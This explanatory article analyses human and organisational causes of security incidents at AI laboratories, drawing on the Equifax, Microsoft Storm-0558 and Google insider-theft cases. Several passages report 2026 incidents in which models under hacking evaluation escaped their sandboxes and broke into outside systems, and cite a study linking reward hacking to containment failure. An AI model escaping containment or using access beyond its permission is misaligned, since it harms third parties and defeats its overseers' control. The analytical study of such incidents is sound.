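# Human and organisational causes of security incidents at AI laboratories

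## What counts as a security incident at an AI laboratory, and what it means to explain one

A security incident is an event in which a person or program accesses, changes, discloses or disables computer systems, data or secrets without authorisation, whether deliberately or by mistake. AI laboratories are the companies that train the most advanced AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Some of their incidents would be familiar to any large firm. Employees have taken files, staff have published things by accident, and intruders have got in through a supplier's software. A less familiar kind occurred in 2026, when models that laboratories were testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of outside organisations. Explaining such an event means working out how much was due to people's decisions about what the model could reach and who was watching it, and how much was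 due to the model itself.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines incidents more broadly, including any occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and any breach of security policy. Under the narrower definition, a weakness such as an unlocked door becomes part of an incident only when someone exploits it or something valuable is lost through it.

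### What a laboratory has to protect

The most obvious thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and runs on. A thief who copies the file can use the model at once, without doing any research. Training methods and the code that implements them are harder to protect. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend a framework for weights, published by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues in 2024, to cover methods. They point out that a training technique can be found in code, internal documents, messages and employees' memories all at once. Some techniques are simple enough to pass on in a casual conversation. Yet one technique can be worth more than any single model, because a rival with enough computing power and engineers can also use it in every later model.

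A laboratory also holds the kinds of sensitive information that most software companies hold. Customers' conversations and uploaded files are private, and plans for unreleased products interest competitors and journalists. Credentials, meaning passwords and the digital keys that programs use to identify themselves to one another, matter mainly because of what they give access to.

Every additional employee or contractor who works with a technique raises the risk of a leak, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, but many techniques are useless until engineers across the company can apply them. The 20 specialists they consulted rated spying through people, and weaknesses in personnel and process, as highly feasible routes for attackers at all five levels of skill and resources in the study. These ratings are expert judgements about the theft of methods, not counts of incidents, and they do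 not establish what caused any particular incident.

AI laboratories used to have to protect mainly their own property and their customers' data. Since July 2026, they have also had to consider the security of other organisations' systems. That month, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) in TIME. Anthropic and Google disclosed cases of unauthorised access by their own models the same year. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which compares the three companies' incidents, argues that security teams are now responsible for the whole arrangement in which a model runs, including its objective, its tools, the networks around it, the monitors and the people with authority over it.

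The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines insider threats to include hostile operations by AI models as well as by employees. The chapter is part of a voluntary July 2025 code for makers of the most advanced models.

### The vocabulary of protection

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine which people or programs may reach which systems or data. Least privilege is the principle that each person or program gets only the access its task requires. In an office building, for example, a cleaner's key card would open the offices but not the safe. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle for both programs and users in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, and NIST's *least privilege* entry still covers both. The principle therefore applies as it stands to an agent, which is an AI model that carries out a task, such as buying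 a train ticket, by taking actions on computers over many steps.

Defence in depth means using several independent protections, so that the failure of one does not let an intruder through. A jeweller locks the shop, locks the safe inside it and sets an alarm. If each fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if a single stolen key opens the shop and the safe and also silences the alarm, the jeweller has something closer to one protection than three. A misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system more open than its owners intended, can remove a layer of protection without anyone noticing.

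An insider is someone with authorised access, such as an employee or contractor, who can misuse it or be tricked. The European definition also covers AI models, but ordinary usage limits the word to people. The ordinary usage is better for sorting causes, because a person's motives and a model's behaviour need different explanations.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can or will do. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching anything outside it. Tests of hacking skill especially need a sandbox because they may use a model with fewer safeguards, since refusals would hide what the model can do. The European Commission's chapter asks laboratories to give evaluators, where appropriate, the version of a model with the fewest safety measures. It also lists sandboxes among the protections against a model copying itself out.

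### What makes something a cause

Under the usual counterfactual test, a factor is a cause of an incident if the incident would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without it.

In an invented case, an engineer at a laboratory wrote down the password to an account and lost the paper on a train. Someone found it, logged in and spent nine days copying training code and customer records. The engineer needed the account only to read test results, but two years earlier a manager had given the account access to everything to meet a project deadline, and nobody had narrowed that access since. The account did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. An automatic alarm went off on the first day, but the alert went to a colleague who was on leave and had no stand-in.

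The break-in would not have happened if the engineer had kept the paper, or if the account had required a phone code. If the account had given access only to test results, the finder would have got in but found little, and if somebody had been at the colleague's desk, the copying would have lasted only hours. So the first two conditions were necessary for the incident to happen, and the other two for it to grow as large as it did. It would make no sense to attribute 40 per cent of the break-in to the lost paper and 60 per cent to the missing phone code, because correcting either one would have prevented it entirely.

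"Human error" accurately describes what the engineer did, and an inquiry starts there. If the laboratory has 500 employees and each loses a password once in twenty years on average, it will have about 25 lost passwords a year. Managers cannot count on reducing that number to zero, but they can control what a lost password gives access to.

The counterfactual test has its own weaknesses. It is too broad, because even electricity would count as a cause of the break-in, so investigators have to limit themselves to conditions that somebody could reasonably have changed. It can also miss a cause when something else would have had the same effect. If the engineer had lost two copies of the password and two strangers had found them, neither loss would pass the test alone, because the other would have led to the same damage. The investigator then has to ask what would have happened if neither copy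 had been lost.

James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, gave the best-known account of how such conditions combine. Reason, a psychologist writing for doctors, contrasted a "person approach", which means finding the individual who made the mistake and disciplining or retraining them, with a "system approach", which means expecting people to make mistakes and finding out why the defences failed. An active error (Reason's term is active failure) is a mistake or violation at the moment things go wrong, by someone in direct contact with the system. A latent condition is an older weakness in the organisation that lets the mistake do harm. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, managers and the people who write procedures, which may or may not have been mistaken, and they can exist for years before they contribute to an incident. Some, such as understaffing and time pressure, make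 errors more likely. Others, such as alarms that nobody trusts, leave lasting gaps in the defences.

Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up. In his account, nearly all accidents require both active errors and latent conditions. At Chernobyl, the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Reason argues that virtually all such acts have earlier causes at higher levels of the organisation, which an investigator who focuses on individual error might miss. Managers can find and repair latent conditions before anything goes wrong, whereas the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee.

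The picture of holes lining up across layers of defence needs some adjustment for computer security. In a hospital the holes line up by bad luck, but an intruder looks for them and can try the same layer repeatedly, and so may find within an afternoon a gap that chance would seldom expose. An AI agent that searches persistently for a way to finish its task can have the same effect.

Investigators also risk finding what they set out to find. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that an accident model's assumptions shape the analysis and therefore its results. In the Domino model of the 1930s, four of the five steps to an injury focus mainly on the person. An investigator who starts from Reason's model will almost always find latent conditions, because almost every act has a history. Finding a latent condition behind an AI incident is therefore weak evidence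 that the AI's properties mattered little.

### Four groups of organisational cause

An incident has a human or organisational cause if it would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without a particular decision, omission, rule, incentive or division of work among people. These causes fall into four groups.

Access covers who or what could reach the system. In the invented case, this includes the account with overly broad access and the missing second proof of identity. Staffing and priorities covers how many people did the work, how experienced they were, and what their managers told them to hurry. This includes the old deadline and the alarm that reached an unattended desk. The European Commission's chapter treats staffing and priorities as a safety matter in its own right. It calls for adequate staffing of evaluation teams and suggests allowing at least 20 business days to assess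 most of the serious risks it covers.

The insider group covers what people with authorised access did, from deliberate theft to the engineer's carelessness with a piece of paper. The remaining group, process, covers the procedures that an organisation followed or should have followed, such as reviews of old permissions, checks before publication and repair of known flaws. It also includes escalation, which means passing a warning to people with the authority to act on it.

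One event can have causes in several groups. When an employee steals documents, the theft belongs under insiders, and how much the employee could open belongs under access. Both may well pass the counterfactual test.

### Capability and disposition

An AI-specific cause is a property of an AI model without which the incident would not have happened or would have been smaller. The property may be a capability (what the model can do) or a disposition (what it tends to do when it can do several things). *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and calls dispositions "propensities".

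In a variant of the invented case, the engineer has saved the password in a shared file. An agent under evaluation finds it, logs in and copies the records because they help with its task. A weaker model would not have worked out what the password opened, and an equally capable model that tended to stop and report such finds would have done no damage. The model's capability and disposition therefore both pass the counterfactual test, and the account's overly broad access still does too.

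*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a simulation study prompted by the Hugging Face intrusion, divides the chain of causes into similar steps. In its model, a badly specified objective led to an incident only if the agent also had a way out, usable permissions and enough time, and defenders were slow to notice. Layered protections worked better than single ones. The figures depend on assumptions the researchers chose, so they illustrate how the causes fit together but do not measure how often each occurs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats an agent's errors much as Reason treats a nurse's, as the causes closest to the incident, which themselves arise from the design of the system and its surroundings.

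Capability and disposition also affect test results differently. In a standard model, the probability that a system succeeds at a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never reduces the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that tendencies need a different formula, because too much can be as bad as too little. They multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the result, so that success is likely only when the tendency θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For example, a system that favours red might have to choose the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight bias can lead it to choose wrongly,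 but if the blue pot holds $200, it can be much more biased and still choose correctly.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured models' tendencies with questions easy enough that ability would not limit the score. They pushed models from six families towards one tendency or another, and found that capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did separately. This is fair evidence that the two are distinct and measurable. But the tendencies they tested were a colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge, which are all quite different from a tendency to break into servers. The later battery by Romero and colleagues covers 28 tendencies, including conscientiousness and conformity, but does not directly measure whether an agent keeps to its permissions.

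People shape a model's dispositions, which blurs the line between AI-specific and organisational causes. A laboratory chooses how to train a model and whether to switch off its refusals for a test, but it may not have chosen the tendency that results. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, says that unsafe tendencies can emerge without being explicitly taught, and tend to do so unpredictably as models grow. The clearest approach is to treat the tendency as an AI-specific cause whatever its origin, and to treat the decision to run a model with that tendency in a particular place with particular safeguards off as an organisational one. The European Commission's chapter makes a similar distinction. It lists capabilities and propensities as sources of risk, and separately lists factors such as a model's access to tools and the level of human oversight,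 which are mostly decisions made by someone at the laboratory.

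## Equifax in 2017 and Microsoft in 2023, two breaches outside AI

Computer scientists have long asked how far security failures come from people and how far from technology. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) tried to answer this question for cash machines. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements and searched the literature. He had a stake in the findings because he was the hired expert for hundreds of customers suing British banks over withdrawals they said they had never made.

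At the time, many banks calculated a customer's PIN by encrypting the account number with a secret key and taking four digits of the result. Anyone who obtained the key could work out every customer's PIN. Equipment designers therefore concentrated on the key and the cipher, and imagined attackers as skilled as a government spy agency. Anderson found that thieves had rarely needed such skills. Only two of the more sophisticated weaknesses in the paper had led to losses, and both could equally be called implementation errors.

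The usual frauds were much simpler. Two men in Winchester stood in queues, watched customers type their PINs, picked up discarded receipts and copied the account numbers onto blank cards. The fraud worked because the banks printed the full account number on the receipt. Another bank had kept theft by staff low by requiring two people to handle new cards and PINs together. Then a protégé of the deputy managing director issued a circular abolishing the requirement to cut costs. Losses rose tenfold, and managers in the affected departments kept quiet to protect their careers. The second case is more informative because the procedure changed while the machines and ciphers apparently stayed the same.

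Anderson concluded that errors of implementation and management caused most of the frauds. The sample was not random, and it would miss any attack skilful enough to leave no trace. Thieves also avoid good ciphers and attack elsewhere, so broken ciphers are rare partly because the ciphers worked. But a senior scientist from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, which had quite different evidence, told a workshop in 1993 that the vast majority of security failures occur in the details of implementation.

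"Implementation" also covers a good deal of technology. At one small institution, a programmer's mistake caused the software to give every customer the same PIN.

### Equifax

Equifax is one of the three large American credit reporting agencies and holds financial records on most adults in the country. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites, released a patch for a flaw that let strangers run commands on a server. Equifax used Struts in a portal where consumers could dispute errors in their files. *Data Protection* (2018), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, and the *Equifax Report* (2018), by the House Oversight Committee, reconstruct what happened next.

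The US government's computer emergency team published a warning about the flaw on 8 March. Equifax's security staff forwarded it the next day to more than 400 people, telling them to install the patch within 48 hours, as company policy required. The mailing list was out of date, and the notice did not reach the people responsible for patching the portal. About a week later Equifax scanned its network for the flaw but did not find it.

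Outsiders had already found Equifax's consumer dispute portal on 10 March and confirmed that it would run their commands, but they took no data. The theft began on 13 May, more than nine weeks after the patch came out. The attackers used the portal to reach a store of unencrypted user names and passwords, which let them into 48 databases unrelated to consumer disputes. They ran about 9,000 queries, far more than the portal's normal work would need.

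Equifax had a device for inspecting network traffic, but it could not read encrypted traffic because its digital certificate had expired. GAO dates the expiry to about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee found that the device had been inactive for 19 months. On 29 July staff installed a new certificate and noticed suspicious traffic almost at once. After more appeared from an address that a German internet provider had leased to a Chinese one, Equifax took the portal offline. The theft had lasted 76 days. GAO reported that at least 145.5 million people were affected, and the House committee later put the figure at 148 million. According to *Equifax Data Breach*, a page kept by the American privacy group EPIC, Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay up to $700 million in a settlement.

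The distinction between active errors and latent conditions sorts most of these steps, though not all of them cleanly.

| Step | Kind of cause | Likely result if Equifax had got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Staff left the portal unpatched | Active error | No theft through this flaw in May |
| The mailing list was out of date | Latent condition | The right people would have known about the flaw |
| The scan missed the portal | Active error if someone set it up badly that week, latent condition if the tool or the inventory of systems was poor | A second chance to patch, two months before the theft |
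| The inspection device lacked a valid certificate | Latent condition | A theft lasting days, perhaps, instead of 76 |
| Passwords lay unencrypted in a shared store | Latent condition | Three databases open to the attackers instead of 51 |
| Databases had no barriers between them, or limits on queries | Latent condition | Fewer records lost, or an earlier alarm |

The evidence that the expired certificate kept staff from noticing the intruders is unusually strong. Investigators usually have to imagine what a working alarm would have done, but when Equifax replaced the certificate and changed little else, staff saw the intruders the same day.

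The missed patch is harder to classify. A nurse's slip may harm a patient within minutes, but the error at Equifax was an omission that lasted for weeks, and the people who made it did not know they were making it. Calling it an "active error" means counting an omission as an action, since it was the attackers who acted at the moment of failure.

Equifax's management gave a simpler explanation. The company dismissed Graeme Payne, a senior manager, for failing to forward the email about Struts, and the next day its former chief executive told Congress that human error was one of the causes. Payne had been one of more than 400 recipients. He told the House committee that a company had a problem if its security relied on a senior vice president passing alerts several layers down. The objection is convincing. If Payne had forwarded the email, the portal might well have been patched, so his omission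 passes the counterfactual test for a cause. But the same email list would have failed again with the next warning.

GAO groups the causes of the Equifax breach under identification, detection, the separation of databases and data governance. These headings came from Equifax's own investigation, so the company had some influence over how outsiders described its failure. The House committee went further and criticised Equifax for lacking clear lines of authority over its computer systems, some of which were decades old.

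### The stolen signing key at Microsoft

When a user logs in to an email service, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The email service checks the signature and opens the mailbox, so the user doesn't have to enter a password at every click. Anyone who holds the key can make tokens in other people's names without knowing their passwords.

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did this with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The group, which investigators associate with the Chinese government, entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024)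 by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government had set up to study major incidents.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. Security teams replace, or "rotate", such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this process in its system for business customers, but staff still changed keys by hand, and infrequently, in the older consumer system, which the company had designed more than 20 years earlier. After the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alerts to tell the responsible teams how old the keys were, and the 2016 key still worked two years later.

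A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. At customers' request, however, Microsoft had built a common service that listed the valid keys for both its consumer and business systems. It had not adequately updated the software kits that developers used to tell the two kinds of key apart, so some applications, including business email, accepted either. With the old key and this flaw, the group could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

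The State Department, a Microsoft customer, was the first to notice the 2023 breach. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to individual mailboxes, and its analysts had written an alert, "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect unusual patterns in that log. The alert went off on 16 June, a day after the department's security centre first saw anomalies. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Most other victims could not have detected the breach this way because they had not bought the log.

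Microsoft's investigators never found out how the group got the key. They investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer powerful enough to break the cipher. In September 2023 the company published a likely explanation. It said that the system that signed tokens had crashed in 2021, that a snapshot of its memory had wrongly included the key, and that the group could reach the snapshot through an engineer's compromised account. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had no evidence of any snapshot containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

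The Cyber Safety Review Board nevertheless concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It gave seven grounds:

- a series of avoidable errors that let the intrusion succeed;
- Microsoft's dependence on a customer to detect it;
- the better controls at rival cloud companies;
- a compromised laptop, from a company Microsoft had bought, that it let onto its network in 2021;
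- the slow correction of the public statement;
- a separate intrusion by a Russian group, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024;
- the importance of Microsoft's products to the economy and national security.

### Judging an organisation without knowing how the thief got in

Part of this verdict does not depend on how the key was stolen. Retiring the 2016 key in 2021 would have made it useless to the intruders in 2023. Without the flaw that let a consumer key open business mailboxes, as the board pointed out, the key would not have given access to the State Department's mail. A working check for forged tokens could also have revealed their use.

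The board's claim that the whole intrusion was preventable is less certain than its claim that rotation would have made the 2016 key invalid. If the group copied the key once, in 2021, and then lost its access, rotation would probably have stopped the intrusion. If the group had lasting access to the place where Microsoft kept its keys, or help from an insider, it could have taken the next key as well. Microsoft's inquiry found no evidence of a malicious insider and considered one unlikely, but nobody has ruled out every form of continuing access.

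The finding about culture requires a longer inference, from particular decisions to a general tendency in the company. The board accepted that any one of the failings might be understandable and based its finding on all of them together. But the manual rotation, the missing alert and the unfinished automation all belonged to one ageing identity system, so counting them separately makes the pattern look broader than it is. The laptop and the slow correction are more independent evidence. The Russian intrusion adds less support because the board did not investigate it. The importance of Microsoft's products is a reason to hold the company to a high standard, but it is not evidence of whether the company met one.

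The comparison with other cloud companies is the strongest evidence. They faced similar attackers, and investigators had linked Storm-0558 to thefts from Google in 2009 and from the security company RSA in 2011. The board found that the other major providers had since worked on defending their systems against stolen keys. It learned about industry practice partly by interviewing those providers, which compete with Microsoft, but the defences they had built still suggest that better protection was practicable at the time.

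Robert Joyce, a member of the board, put the point more narrowly in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), describing decisions that gave security too low a priority as "a root cause". Microsoft had used "root cause" to mean the way the key left its systems, which remains unknown. The two uses are compatible, since a decision can be a cause of the damage without explaining how the key was stolen. Adam Shostack, a specialist in security design, calls the review a well-earned rebuke that gave the company the benefit of the doubt (*CSRB Report on Microsoft*, Shostack + Friends Blog). The published evidence supports the judgement about priorities, while the one about culture is plausible but less well supported.

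Both attackers and defenders contributed to each breach. Storm-0558 understood identity systems in detail, and a less capable group with the same key might have achieved little. By the counterfactual test, the attackers' skill and intentions were causes, as were Microsoft's decisions. Inquiries concentrate on the decisions, which a company can change, but the division between attacker and defender is less clear when the intruder is a laboratory's own model.

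### What breach statistics count

Two cases cannot show how common such causes are. The largest regular survey is the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) from Verizon, an American telecoms company. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents, over 22,000 of them confirmed breaches, collected from almost a hundred contributors such as police forces, insurers and forensic firms. A breach here means the confirmed disclosure of data to someone without authorisation. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that the "human element" was present in 62 per cent of breaches, up from 60 per cent a year earlier. Third parties were involved in 48 per cent, up from 30 per cent. Exploiting a software flaw had become the most common way in, at 31 per cent.

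Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) describes the human element as people falling for a deception or making an error. From that edition, the measure excludes malicious insiders, such as an employee who deliberately steals files, according to SANS's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024). The components in the 2025 figures, as reproduced by the security company DomainTools, were the abuse of passwords and other credentials (32 per cent), deception (23 per cent), errors (14 per cent) and interaction with malicious software (7 per cent). These add up to 76 per cent, more than the overall figure of about 60 per cent, because one breach can involve several components.

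"Third party" is a broad category. Alex Pinto, who leads the research, said in Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) that it includes flaws in a supplier's software, since the choice of supplier affects whether a customer is vulnerable. According to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, the category covers attackers who exploit a flaw in a supplier's product, steal data that a supplier holds, or enter through a supplier's connection to the customer. The Microsoft intrusion was a third-party breach for the State Department, though the systems that failed were Microsoft's own.

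Verizon records what was present in a breach, so its figure of 62 per cent does not divide breaches into those caused by people and those caused by technology. The human and third-party shares add up to 110 per cent, so at least one breach in ten involved both. Several causes can each be necessary for the same breach, as with the engineer's lost password.

A human element can also be present in every breach without explaining which companies are breached. Suppose that somebody falls for a fake email at each of 100 companies, and that only the ten companies that don't require a second proof of identity are breached. A survey of the breaches would find a human element in all ten, but the missing check explains why those companies were breached and the other 90 were not. To see this, a researcher would need data on the other 90, which a survey of breaches leaves out.

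The measure also misses human causes. The Equifax attackers came in through a software flaw and did not need to trick anybody, so a similar breach today might not count towards the 62 per cent, even though the mailing list, the expired certificate and the unencrypted passwords were human failures. TechTarget quotes a similar point from the 2026 report, that breaches involving third parties often come down to weak authentication or a failure to apply least privilege, though many seem at first to be beyond the victim's control.

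The statistics also don't cover the newest kind of incident, in which laboratories' own models break into other organisations. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers November 2024 to October 2025, so it ends before the 2026 disclosures of such incidents.

### The problem of hindsight

Knowing how the Equifax breach ended makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read a short account of a war in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent among those told that the British had won. In a further experiment, people tried to answer as if they did not know the outcome,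 and still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that accident investigators should reconstruct what the people involved knew, what else they were dealing with and why their choices made sense to them. Saying that people "should have" renewed a certificate describes a world in which the accident did not happen, but does not explain why competent people acted as they did.

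This is a fair challenge to the review of Microsoft, whose central paragraph consists largely of sentences beginning "If Microsoft had". For an engineer in 2021, pausing key rotation was a reasonable response, because rotation had just contributed to an outage that customers noticed immediately, whereas an old key harms nobody until someone steals it. At Equifax, the security team was sending one more urgent notice to hundreds of people and had little reason to suppose that it would matter more than the others.

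Slow patching is also common. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and the median time for a full repair was 43 days. Most late patches do not lead to the theft of 145 million people's records, so investigators who started from all late patches, instead of from the disaster, would probably judge each one more mildly.

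Some of these lapses broke rules that already existed, so hindsight bias does not excuse them all. Equifax's own policy required a patch within 48 hours. The House Oversight Committee found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, 79 of them on devices that monitored its most important systems, even though a certificate carries its expiry date from the start. A Senate inquiry found that an internal audit in 2015 had already reported a backlog of more than 8,500 unpatched flaws, and EPIC summarises the inquiry's verdict as a failure to address known risks. Microsoft had also set its own date for retiring the key. A temporary pause after the outage was defensible, but leaving it in place for two years, with no alert about old keys, is much harder to defend.

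A broken rule is still weaker evidence than it may appear, because large organisations have thousands of rules and an investigator who looks hard enough after a disaster will find one that somebody broke. The evidence is stronger when people had a specific warning and the time and means to act on it. Equifax's repeated certificate failures and its 2015 audit meet that standard fairly well. The flaw that let consumer keys open business mailboxes does not, because Microsoft did not know about it before the intrusion.

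The State Department's analysts are a useful comparison because they had no hindsight either. They wrote their alert before anyone knew of the stolen key, based on three years' experience with suspicious access to mailboxes. When the alert went off, they rated the event as only moderate but still called Microsoft, on the Friday before a holiday weekend.

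## The Google engineer who copied AI secrets with valid access

Unlike the intruders at Equifax and Microsoft, who had to find a way in, Google software engineer Linwei Ding already had a staff badge, a company laptop and permission to read much of what he took. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the supercomputers on which Google trains its AI models. Google did not find out until the end of December 2023. The documents were worth stealing because of AI, but no AI model played any part in the theft, and its known causes were all human or organisational.

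Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that ran its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job entitled him to see confidential information about the hardware, the software that managed it and the AI models that ran on it. The files he copied described Google's own AI chip, the TPU, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The Wire China, a news magazine, reported that by the time of the trial prosecutors counted more than 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, and called 105 of the documents trade secrets.

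Ding had been in touch with a recruiter in China since August 2020. In June 2022, weeks after his first upload, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. He spent the following winter in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

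### The controls that Google had

The indictment lists many protections. Prosecutors had a reason to present them favourably, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Still, readers can use the list to ask why each control failed to stop the engineer.

Google limited access to the most sensitive documents to employees whose work related to them, including Ding. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports his lawyers' argument at trial that much of the material was open to a wide range of Google's staff and contractors. The jury convicted him, but its verdict does not establish how many people could open the files. Stricter application of least privilege might have kept some of the chip designs from him, but not all of the material, since he needed much of it for his work.

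A second control monitored data leaving Google's network. Ding copied the contents of documents into new files, which lacked the labels that this control used to recognise confidential material. Google's monitoring software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. If a filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000, security staff would have 600 false alarms to investigate every day. Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 within three months, so an alarm that worked at the start would have prevented most of the loss.

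Google also required employees to report remote work from abroad, and automatically restricted network access for those who travelled to China. The indictment does not make clear whether Google knew about Ding's five-month stay there in the winter of 2022. The rule against conflicting outside work was easier to evade because it depended on employees' honesty.

When Ding went to China again in late 2023, he left his badge with an intern and asked her to scan it from time to time so that he would appear to be in the office. She did so on 4, 6 and 8 December. Google had an automatic alert for when an employee's badge and computer were in different places, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up, and that colleagues often swiped badges for one another after Google began requiring staff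 to return to the office. If so, the attendance policy had made badge records less useful for security.

### The inquiry that closed too early

Google caught Ding once before the end of December 2023, when security staff noticed that he had uploaded another 66 files from China to a personal account on 2 December. Some of the files contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was planning to change jobs and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator questioned him by video. Ding said he had no other job and no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material in his possession, and the investigator closed the case.

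The intern had scanned Ding's badge in California that same day, while Ding took the call in China. Google's logs already held records of his earlier uploads, from May 2022 to May 2023. Google found them three weeks later, when it searched the logs after someone outside the company reported that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

An earlier search might have limited what happened after the copying, though it could not have undone the copying itself. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. The investigator had already closed the case by then. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but Google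 detected only the theft of the 66 files.

The 8 December decision looks worse in hindsight than it was. The investigator had a small upload, a plausible excuse and a signed promise, and probably had similar cases waiting. But even without suspecting Ding of spying, Google had an obvious reason to check his earlier transfers, because he had just broken a rule about moving files and might have done so before.

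Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour of the tip, but he was still able to enter the campus on a guest badge the next morning and delete thousands of files from his laptop. Google locked the laptop half an hour later. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend the theft to benefit a foreign government or know that it will. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions. Ding's uploads had ended by spring 2023, but the evidence that he hoped for business with the Chinese state dated from that September onwards. That evidence showed only that he had by then "developed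 an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as the judge put it (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

The theft convictions stood. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. The recommended maximum under the sentencing guidelines was six months. Both sides have appealed. The government wants the espionage convictions reinstated, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is contesting his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

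How much harm he did is uncertain. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the documents to anyone or opened them after the upload, and an expert for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. This uncertainty matters less for judging Google's security than it did for his sentence, because the same controls would have failed against someone who did pass the files on.

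### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in a federal court in California. The complaint alleges that Li copied confidential material about xAI's chatbot, Grok, shortly before resigning to join OpenAI, and that he tried to hide the copying. xAI says it discovered this from its logs a few weeks later, and that Li admitted taking files when it confronted him. In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order protects xAI while the case continues, but does not decide whether the allegations are true.

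If xAI's account is right, it noticed the copying within weeks, compared with 19 months at Google, but only after the files had gone. The alleged destination was an American competitor, so a company that looked only for links to foreign governments would have missed it.

### Why insiders are hard to stop

No legitimate user logs in with a stolen password, but an insider who opens a design document to steal it may look the same as one who opens it for work, because the two differ only in intent. Most other signs of insider theft are also weak, because engineers take notes, talk to recruiters and travel to see their families, and very few of them steal anything.

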